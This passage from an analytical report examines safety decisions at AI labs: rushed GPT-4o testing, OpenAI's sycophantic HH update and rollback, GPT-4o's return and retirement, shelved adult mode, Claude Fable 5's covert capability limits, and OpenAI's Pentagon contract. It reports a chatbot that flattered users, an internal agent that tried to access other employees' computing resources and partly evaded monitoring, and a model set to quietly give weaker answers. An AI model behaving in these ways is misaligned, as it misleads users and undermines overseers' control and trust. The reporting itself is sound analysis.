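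The voting rules determine who can replace the leadership, which is a slow and drastic way to stop a launch. They don't let a tester who has doubts about next week's release delay it.

OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with this one. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* reports that the company filed a confidential draft in May 2026, four days after the verdict, and that Altman said in September it would not list its shares that year because it was concentrating on safety concerns. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* quotes a vaguer reason the company gave in June, that it wanted to do things that were "likely easier as a private company". Regulators can already read OpenAI's account of its risks, but the company doesn't have to publish it until 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors.

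### How often leaders bypass review

These records contain few examples of a leader avoiding or overruling a safety review. According to Murati, Altman said a model didn't need a review, but it got one anyway. Microsoft went ahead with its test in India before the review. At Meta, employees' messages indicate that Zuckerberg refused controls his safety staff wanted. Meta's content rules did go through review, but the dangerous passages were still there afterward. Anthropic's filing describes what might go wrong in future, and isn't evidence of whether its leaders have done any of these things.

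Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's leaders twice tried to avoid the Deployment Safety Board. That would be 5% of the time if 40 models and updates were due for review, but 25% if only eight were. Musk's lawyers would have presented the same two incidents in either case.

The real number of incidents is also uncertain. Lawyers for Musk and New Mexico could demand documents and had strong reason to use the most damaging ones, so they probably didn't leave out many cases as damaging and well documented as those they used. But some cases would leave no document. Murati's became known because she asked Kwon a question, and if she hadn't, there might have been nothing for a lawyer to find. A dated list of every release and its review would show how often OpenAI skipped a review, but not how often a chief executive persuaded reviewers to change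 their minds.

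## Launch dates, usage targets and the GPT-4o releases

OpenAI's GPT-4o has the best-documented release history of any frontier model. Safety staff complained to reporters about the testing done before its May 2024 launch, and a year later OpenAI published an account of an update that went wrong. More than 40 current and former employees then spoke to The New York Times, many of them about that update.

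### One week of tests in May 2024

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. Three people said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and one of the three said the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

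OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, who spoke anonymously, said the timing was tight but thought a week was enough to complete the tests. He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed, spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

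If OpenAI would really have used the fallback, a bad test result would have changed the model but not the launch date. Employees also expected GPT-4o to pass. So the launch date clearly shortened the testing, but there is no evidence that longer tests would have caught a danger that the shorter ones missed. The Advisory Group's lack of time is more worrying than the single week of tests, because subtle problems take longer to recognise than alarming ones.

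Some outside testing also finished after the launch. More than 100 external testers worked on GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024, according to OpenAI's system card. This may not have been a lapse, because the company had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work.

### From months to days

OpenAI told the Post that it would allow more time in future, but nine months later the Financial Times reported that testing had become even shorter. Eight people, either staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3, a new reasoning model, had days. The Financial Times's sources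 said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called the practice "reckless".

Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. The main tests of GPT-4o had already taken only a week, so much of the fall in testing time from six months to days probably happened before 2025. If so, the Financial Times had found that the kind of rush OpenAI's own staff had hoped not to repeat was becoming normal.

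Automating tests doesn't address two of the complaints, which were about what OpenAI tested. To find out whether someone could make a model dangerous by training it further, for example on biological data, a company has to do that extra training itself, with special datasets and outside experts. OpenAI had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. It replied that there was no agreed requirement for such tests and that it documented its methods openly.

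The other complaint was that testers sometimes received a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model that the company changed before release. OpenAI said these checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. But a small change can matter a good deal, as OpenAI found later that month with an update it expected to be "fairly subtle".

### How the April 2025 update got through

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch. For the next one, engineers separately tested changes to the model's use of feedback, its memory and the freshness of its data, and each change looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

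Changes that are harmless on their own can add up in this way. In the invented example about the weak business plan, a flattering answer received a higher reward than a candid one once liking made up over 40% of the reward. If liking starts at 30%, two changes that each add 6 percentage points are safe separately but bring it to 42% together. An engineer who tests each change alone will approve both.

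The engineers produced many candidate versions, and the company narrowed them to a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. A team called Model Behavior, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

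OpenAI began releasing HH, an update to GPT-4o, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman announced that the update had improved intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT's flattery was absurd. When one user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

By Sunday Altman had conceded in a post that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were too sycophantic (quoted in Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which gives ChatGPT its standing instructions. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies and found that the old prompt had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, publicly blamed the old prompt for unintended effects.

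The new prompt reduced the flattery but did not change the training behind it. On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Meanwhile, staff met in an improvised war room to find the cause. According to Fortune, Altman said on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users.

OpenAI could act so fast because HH's flattery was ridiculous enough for people to mock in public.

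### The version OpenAI went back to

The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. It was probably the update that Willison noted on 27 March, when OpenAI announced it in a single tweet. Altman's complaint about the last couple of updates covered both GG and HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI told users they now had a version with "more balanced behavior", which was true in comparison with HH.

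The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH can't account for a problem that lasted through the spring and summer, because it was ChatGPT's default model for only a few days. Hundreds of millions of people then went back to GG, the earlier version, and OpenAI didn't replace GPT-4o as the default until August. People disagree about how far any version caused these crises, and OpenAI is among those who say it isn't clear whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

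OpenAI also had some warning before it released HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into the emails. At the time, the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

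### Usage figures or a missing test

OpenAI's managers may have launched HH because they cared more about usage than about their own experts' judgement, or because they had no test for sycophancy and heard only a vague warning. These problems would need different remedies, since a new test helps little if managers are willing to ignore its results.

Much of the evidence of product pressure at OpenAI concerns usage. In early 2023 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, hired an audience-measurement company, and puzzled researchers asked him why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure. A Wall Street Journal article, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), describes dashboards of daily active users that staff could consult and that the company praised at town-hall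 meetings. It also describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the answers users preferred in millions of daily side-by-side comparisons. Someone who worked on the model called the resulting rise in usage a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too much on such data could make the model unsafe.

OpenAI says it launched HH because of positive signals from users who tried it, which fits this evidence. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the return rate as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Return rates often do reflect usefulness, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

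Other facts support the explanation that OpenAI lacked the right test. Its launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and its formal tests of behaviour generally looked good. HH had also scored well on safety before the A/B test began, so OpenAI used usage figures to choose between versions that had passed its existing safety tests. Neither OpenAI nor the Times blamed a deadline, as the critics of the 2024 launch did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* claims that management approved HH to prioritise engagement. The Times reported that performance metrics prevailed, which is a weaker claim about motive.

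The accounts differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the channel was separate from the formal review. OpenAI admits that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. If both are accurate, a manager who had asked the team what felt off would probably have got a clear answer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists who authorised the release as an open question.

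OpenAI was working on a test for sycophancy but hadn't finished it, even though Anthropic had developed one in 2022, researchers had published others, and OpenAI's own Model Spec already told its models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI had, however, been measuring return visits for two years. Commercial priorities may therefore have mattered long before anyone met to discuss HH, by affecting which measurements the company built first. A more innocent explanation is that people at OpenAI saw flattery as a matter of style. The company says it hadn't focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But in 2020 its policy researchers had studied people's dependence on Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology. One of them, Gretchen Krueger, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

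The return to GG offers a partial comparison, because OpenAI's leaders knew by then that GG was sycophantic and restored it anyway. This counts against the idea that a test alone would have solved the problem. It doesn't show that they were protecting usage, because the reported reason was GG's technical ability, and a recent version may also have been the quickest to restore.

The most likely explanation for HH is that OpenAI trusted measurements over hunches, and it measured usage but not flattery. OpenAI withdrew HH as soon as the fault was obvious, so a sycophancy test with a clear failing mark would probably have stopped it, though the same test might not have stopped GG.

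### What OpenAI promised, and GPT-5

In its post-mortem of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even if staff couldn't measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's unease could have stopped the HH update, although someone would still have had to decide that it was serious enough. OpenAI also planned to add sycophancy tests, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. At the end of July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

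GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on emotional attachment found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

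OpenAI continued to learn from users' preferences. According to OpenAI's launch post, GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers each question, trains continuously on signals that include which responses people prefer. Using preferences to choose between models is less risky than using them to shape the answers themselves, and the company says it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. GPT-5's launch is the best evidence that OpenAI would accept a less ingratiating product once it understood the problem. Many users disliked the colder tone and soon tested that willingness by demanding GPT-4o back.

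### Code Orange and code red

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and assigned more people and resources to the problem. Turley declared another in October because of competition. He told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users before the end of the year.

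OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If all of them stopped using ChatGPT, a team trying to increase usage by 5% would hardly notice. By tracking the usage target, staff could therefore learn almost nothing about the people most at risk.

The target doesn't show that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards. In the same month, the company released an update that, by its own measurements, gave 65% fewer answers that broke its mental health guidelines. Altman also said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI let users choose a friendlier personality. Competition may have made him more willing to believe that the risk had been reduced, but that wouldn't show he was wrong.

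On Monday 1 December Altman declared a "code red". Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising. In his memo he also asked for better speed and reliability, but the Journal article that Low reposted reports that his first priority was "better use of user signals", and that reaching the top of LM Arena was one example of the aim.

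Seven months after HH, Altman was asking for more of the kind of data that had contributed to the model's flattery. According to the Journal, he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and could now enjoy the benefits. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The experiments on user feedback give some reason for doubt, because a model can learn to please a small minority of users in harmful ways that don't show up in its average scores.

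Executives also overruled employees who wanted to postpone GPT-5.2, which OpenAI planned to release the week after the code red. This is clear evidence of production pressure but weaker evidence about safety, because the employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model, and the article doesn't describe a safety objection. The pressure came from the business market as well as from consumers. Executives hoped GPT-5.2 would appeal especially to programmers and businesses, and Fortune (2025) linked the code red to both competition for business customers and rivals' technical progress.

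### Whether behaviour has since blocked a launch

OpenAI's promise to let bad behaviour block a launch is hard to check, because the public rarely learns about updates the company holds back. Nobody outside OpenAI would have heard of the HH update if the Model Behavior team had prevailed. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced holding back any ChatGPT update since then for flattery or another personality problem.

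The closest example involves an agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers. When OpenAI redeployed this model internally, it replayed some of the work in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed actions, the model tried and failed to access other employees' computing resources.

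This suggests that bad behaviour can interrupt a model's use inside OpenAI. But an attempted login, unlike a flattering tone, is a definite event that a reviewer can find in a log, so the case is only weak evidence of what the company would do with another model like HH.

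## Reversals after public reaction

Public complaints can push an AI company towards caution or away from it. In April 2025, users mocked a ChatGPT update for its flattery, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, which made the product somewhat safer. Less than four months later, users demanded the return of GPT-4o, the model that had flattered them, and OpenAI restored it just as quickly.

### Four publics

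The public that AI companies respond to includes at least four groups. Vocal users post complaints, sign petitions and cancel subscriptions. Most of the wider public never contacts the companies, which can learn its views from opinion polls. Journalists and campaigners uncover problems and keep attention on them. Investors and officials react to all of this, and can withhold money, contracts or legal permission.

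Vocal users can be a very small group. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found 1,482 public English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o over nine days in August 2025, from only 381 accounts. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. Many more people complained elsewhere or without the hashtag, but they weren't a representative sample of users either.

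Polls also include people who never complain, and they can show demand as well as worry. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* cites a finding by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute that about one in five American adults have used an AI to simulate a romantic partner. But a poll showing general concern about AI doesn't identify a feature to withdraw, whereas people posting under #keep4o wanted one particular model. OpenAI didn't mention polls in its published explanations for restoring GPT-4o and revising its Pentagon contract. General concern probably affects companies more slowly and more through politicians.

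### GPT-4o's return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) notes that there was no notice period. Old conversations reopened in the closest version of GPT-5. OpenAI wanted to spare users a confusing menu of models, which had left many on GPT-4o without ever trying anything newer. The week before, it had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Removing the model was therefore a cautious step, even if caution wasn't the main reason for it.

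Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. He said OpenAI would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

About 27% of the posts Lai studied expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work; some did both. Others objected mainly to losing the choice. Lai argues that this loss helped turn private grievances into a collective protest, but the study can show only which complaints appeared together. If Lai is right, a few weeks' notice might have prevented much of the anger.

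OpenAI may also have had a financial reason to restore GPT-4o. The headline of Ticong (2025), *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, links the decision to lost subscribers, and OpenAI restored the model only for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Both explanations could be true, since subscribers who miss a model's warmth may cancel.

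OpenAI restored GPT-4o but later restricted how people could use it. In September it began sending some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that such changes became part of the dispute, which produced 61,846 original #keep4o posts in several languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Questions about GPT-4o dominated a public question session in October. Altman said the model was harming some users but promised to keep it for paying adults, at least for now.

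On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. This time OpenAI went ahead, though business and education customers could keep using the model in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

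OpenAI faced much the same demand twice and responded differently, so the protest alone can't explain its decisions. Several things had changed by 2026. The company had given two weeks' notice, its newer models let users adjust their warmth, and it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure also understates the demand, because only paying users could choose the model and they had to find it in a submenu for every new chat.

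OpenAI's legal risk had also grown. Shortly before it retired GPT-4o, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and a killing involving ChatGPT users. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI was retiring the model partly because it had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. The plaintiffs' lawyers say their lawsuits led to the retirement. They have an interest in saying so, but their claim is consistent with OpenAI having known about the model's faults for months before it acted.

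Some people who wanted to keep GPT-4o thought removing it was more dangerous than keeping it. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide. A former therapist feared that losing it could lead some users to kill themselves. But the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. These accounts don't show whether the model helped more people than it harmed.

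A large protest against a model's removal doesn't prove that the model was good for its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. A model that made people unhealthily dependent might therefore have more defenders than one that served them well.

### Adult mode

Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI employees argued over whether to let the companion app Replika use the company's technology. Some thought this was risky, while others said adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

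In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to verified adults. He made a similar argument about freedom, saying that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults". The company planned to launch the feature in December, postponed it to early 2026, and said on 29 January that it was still in progress. By 25 March it had shelved the plan indefinitely.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, describes objections from three groups. Advisers warned that sexual conversations could create unhealthy attachments, and one feared that ChatGPT would become a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees couldn't see how the feature served the company's mission. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with little upside.

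The feature also didn't work well enough. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of checking identity documents. Its estimates were wrong about 10% of the time according to The Next Web, or more than 10% according to Axios.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people try to use adult mode and 100,000 of them are under 18. If the system misjudges the age of 10% of each group, it admits 10,000 minors and turns away 90,000 adults. OpenAI could make the system stricter to admit fewer minors, but it would then turn away more of the adults the feature was for. The company had already begun using age prediction to find users under 18, but failing to identify a teenager matters less when the teenager only gets the ordinary chatbot.

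Little of the reported opposition came from ordinary users. Public anger at xAI may still have indirectly made OpenAI more careful, because Axios reports that the scandal over sexualised images made by xAI's Grok had alarmed OpenAI's investors. OpenAI had also just told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the main risks to its business.

A change of business strategy would also explain the decision. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in the same week, and investors reportedly wanted the company to focus on a combined chatbot and coding product for businesses. The investors objected to the balance of risk and reward, so they might have accepted the same risk for a more profitable feature. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, so it could still revive the plan.

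### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several restrictions. When someone asked for dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology, the system openly passed the request to a less capable model. For requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Anthropic set Fable 5 up to give weaker answers without telling the user.

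Anthropic disclosed the capability limits on Claude Fable 5 in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Within hours, researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but some of the people affected built AI systems for a living and had large audiences online.

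By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the limits visible. It didn't say it would remove them, and it warned that it might block more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers that detect forbidden ones. The change therefore gave people who objected to the secrecy most of what they wanted, but did very little for those who objected to the restriction itself.

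Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for advanced AI research while denying that help to others, so the technology would keep advancing and Anthropic's power would grow. Making the restriction visible couldn't resolve this objection. Anthropic had defended the restriction as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. The disagreement is partly about whether Anthropic can be trusted with an advantage that it denies to its rivals.

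It isn't clear that the change made the model safer. Rule-breakers who see a limit know to rephrase the request or use another model, but they may not realize that an answer has been secretly weakened. Hidden limits can also mislead honest researchers, who may think an idea has failed when the cause was a weakened answer. They would also make it harder for users to trust the model in other work.

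Anthropic changed course so soon after the criticism on social media that the criticism almost certainly prompted the decision. Other concerns may have made the company take it seriously. Developers are important customers, and some had already complained that quiet changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, had made the tool worse. Anthropic had also filed confidential paperwork for a share sale just over a week earlier.

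### OpenAI's Pentagon contract

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Early in 2026 it wanted to extend this work to its classified networks. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it lost its contract on 27 February. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal, which it said protected the same red lines in a different way.

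The public reacted immediately. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates by the app-analytics company Sensor Tower that American uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled on Saturday. One-star reviews rose almost ninefold, and Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Instagram account quitGPT gained about 10,000 followers.

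ChatGPT lost far fewer users than one might infer from these figures. Its daily American users fell 13% on Saturday but were only about 2% below the previous week's level, and its worldwide daily users rose on Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. But OpenAI couldn't have known over the weekend how long the reaction would last, and a small loss may look alarming when a rival is gaining customers by refusing the same work.

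*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman spent part of the weekend defending the agreement in a public question session on X. He then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to rework it. On Monday 2 March OpenAI published new terms, which appear alongside the original ones in its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

The original contract banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing law. Mills points out that the ban didn't cover information anyone can buy from data brokers, such as records of people's locations, web browsing and finances. The new wording prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and explicitly covers data bought from companies. OpenAI said the Pentagon had also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency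 couldn't use its services without a new agreement.

OpenAI announced no change to the clauses on autonomous weapons or to the rule allowing the military to use its models for "all lawful purposes". Critics also noticed that the new ban covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. In *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to curb mass surveillance*, Kundu quotes the researcher Tyson Brody, who worries that the government could collect Americans' data and call the collection incidental.

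The public reaction very probably caused the new wording. OpenAI had described the original contract as having more guardrails than any previous agreement of its kind, then reopened it within three days. Altman said the company wanted to make the point about surveillance especially clear because "there was so much focus on this". He also admitted that rushing the announcement had been a mistake.

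Like users, OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, which argues that leaks about how eagerly OpenAI had pursued the deal were probably decisive in the reversal. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original wording had left too many questions open. The Pentagon insisted that it had never intended to spy on Americans. If so, it gave up little by agreeing to the change.

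It is harder to know whether the new clauses changed what the military can do. Mills reported at the time that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. The clauses' usefulness also depends on how well OpenAI can detect violations and whether it is willing to end the contract over one.

### Harms that take longer to notice

Another dispute about the Pentagon's work with OpenAI became public only through a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how The Intercept sued for the military's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", one that would rarely turn down a military request.

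*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon signed a document on 6 February 2026 that appears to accept the contract version containing this clause. OpenAI says that the clause came from an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract doesn't include it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later.

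If OpenAI is right, it protected a safeguard when no outsider was watching, so public pressure wasn't the reason. If the lawyer's first answer was right, OpenAI accepted a weaker safeguard and was not criticized for it for seven months. The people who deleted ChatGPT in February were reacting to terms that OpenAI had chosen to publish.

The Fable 5 protest also depended on Anthropic disclosing what it was doing, which critics read within hours. A company that hid the same practice might have avoided the protest, at least until somebody found out. Critics can reduce this incentive to stay silent by treating undisclosed practices more harshly than disclosed ones.

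Slow harms are hard to notice even when nobody hides them. Almost nobody campaigned against the sycophantic version that OpenAI restored in April 2025, because a person who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may not think anything is wrong. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

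These harms eventually drew a response. Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, died in April 2025. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT ten months after Raine's death. Meanwhile, journalists, support groups and lawyers had collected enough cases to show a pattern that no individual user could see, partly because some victims had saved conversations or families willing to speak. A small harm to millions of people, such as becoming slightly less willing to apologise, leaves no comparable evidence.

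### Does public reaction make companies safer?

Public pressure pushed OpenAI towards tighter limits on surveillance, but also away from a less flattering default. Users also complain about refusals and lectures, and when OpenAI retired GPT-4o it promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Removing refusals that really are unnecessary needn't make a model less safe. But users notice refusals that inconvenience them and rarely learn when one has prevented harm, so their complaints will tend to push companies towards fewer refusals.

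In the fast reversals, critics asked for something specific, and the company could grant at least part of it while keeping its main plan. OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default and its contract with the Pentagon, and Anthropic kept its restriction on AI development. Protests therefore seem more likely to change the terms of a decision than to stop it. Adult mode is the exception, but the reported opposition to it came mainly from advisers, employees and investors.

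| Case | Direction of pressure | Time to reversal | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's return, August 2025 | Away from caution | One day to the promise; five days for all paying users | Cancelled subscriptions; users needing time to move their work |
| GPT-4o's retirement, February 2026 | Petitions to keep it; lawsuits and support groups against it | Six months after its return | Few remaining users; warmer replacements; OpenAI's own safety concerns |
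| Adult mode, shelved March 2026 | Towards caution | About five months | Technical failures; small expected profit; a shift towards business products |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | Towards openness; effect on caution unclear | About one day | Important developer customers; planned share sale |
| OpenAI's Pentagon terms, March 2026 | Towards caution | Three days | Employee criticism and leaks; a real gap in the wording; little cost to the Pentagon |

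## Computing cost as a reason to release, withhold or test less

French-Owen wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that "nearly everything is a rounding error compared to GPU cost". GPUs, or graphics processors, are the chips that train AI models and run them for users. If he is right, hiring ten more safety researchers would add little to a frontier lab's spending, but giving them the chips they ask for would add a noticeable amount.

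The cost of chips can affect safety decisions in three ways. Safety research and testing use chips that could otherwise train models or serve customers. Safeguards that check a model's answers make every answer more expensive. And a company may withhold a model because it can't afford to run it for everyone.

The direct cost of ordinary tests probably matters least. OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready for GPT-4o, while it plans to spend about $600 billion on data centres and chips by 2030, according to Ghaffary, in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*. A company with that budget has little reason to shorten a week of tests to save money. Time is scarcer than money, and so are chips that are free in a given week. French-Owen's team had to forecast how much capacity Codex would need at launch, and a large safety experiment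 planned for the same week could have competed for that capacity.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later it disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that share.

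In its quarterly reviews of the computing budget, OpenAI gave the team far less than the pledge implied. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including experiments in using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of chips had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

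OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a finding by The New Yorker that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The pledge was a weak constraint because, on the loosest interpretation, OpenAI could have claimed to be on schedule when it disbanded the team.

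The pledge would also have become easier to keep over time, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Tae Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reports that OpenAI put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. (Companies measure data centres by the electrical power they use.) If the pledge meant running a fifth of the 2023 capacity, or 0.04 gigawatts, continuously, it would have taken up about 7% of OpenAI's capacity in 2024 and 2% in 2025. The real shares might have been higher, since "secured" could include chips ordered but not yet received. But the team wanted its chips in 2023 and early 2024, when each one was a larger share of the company's total.

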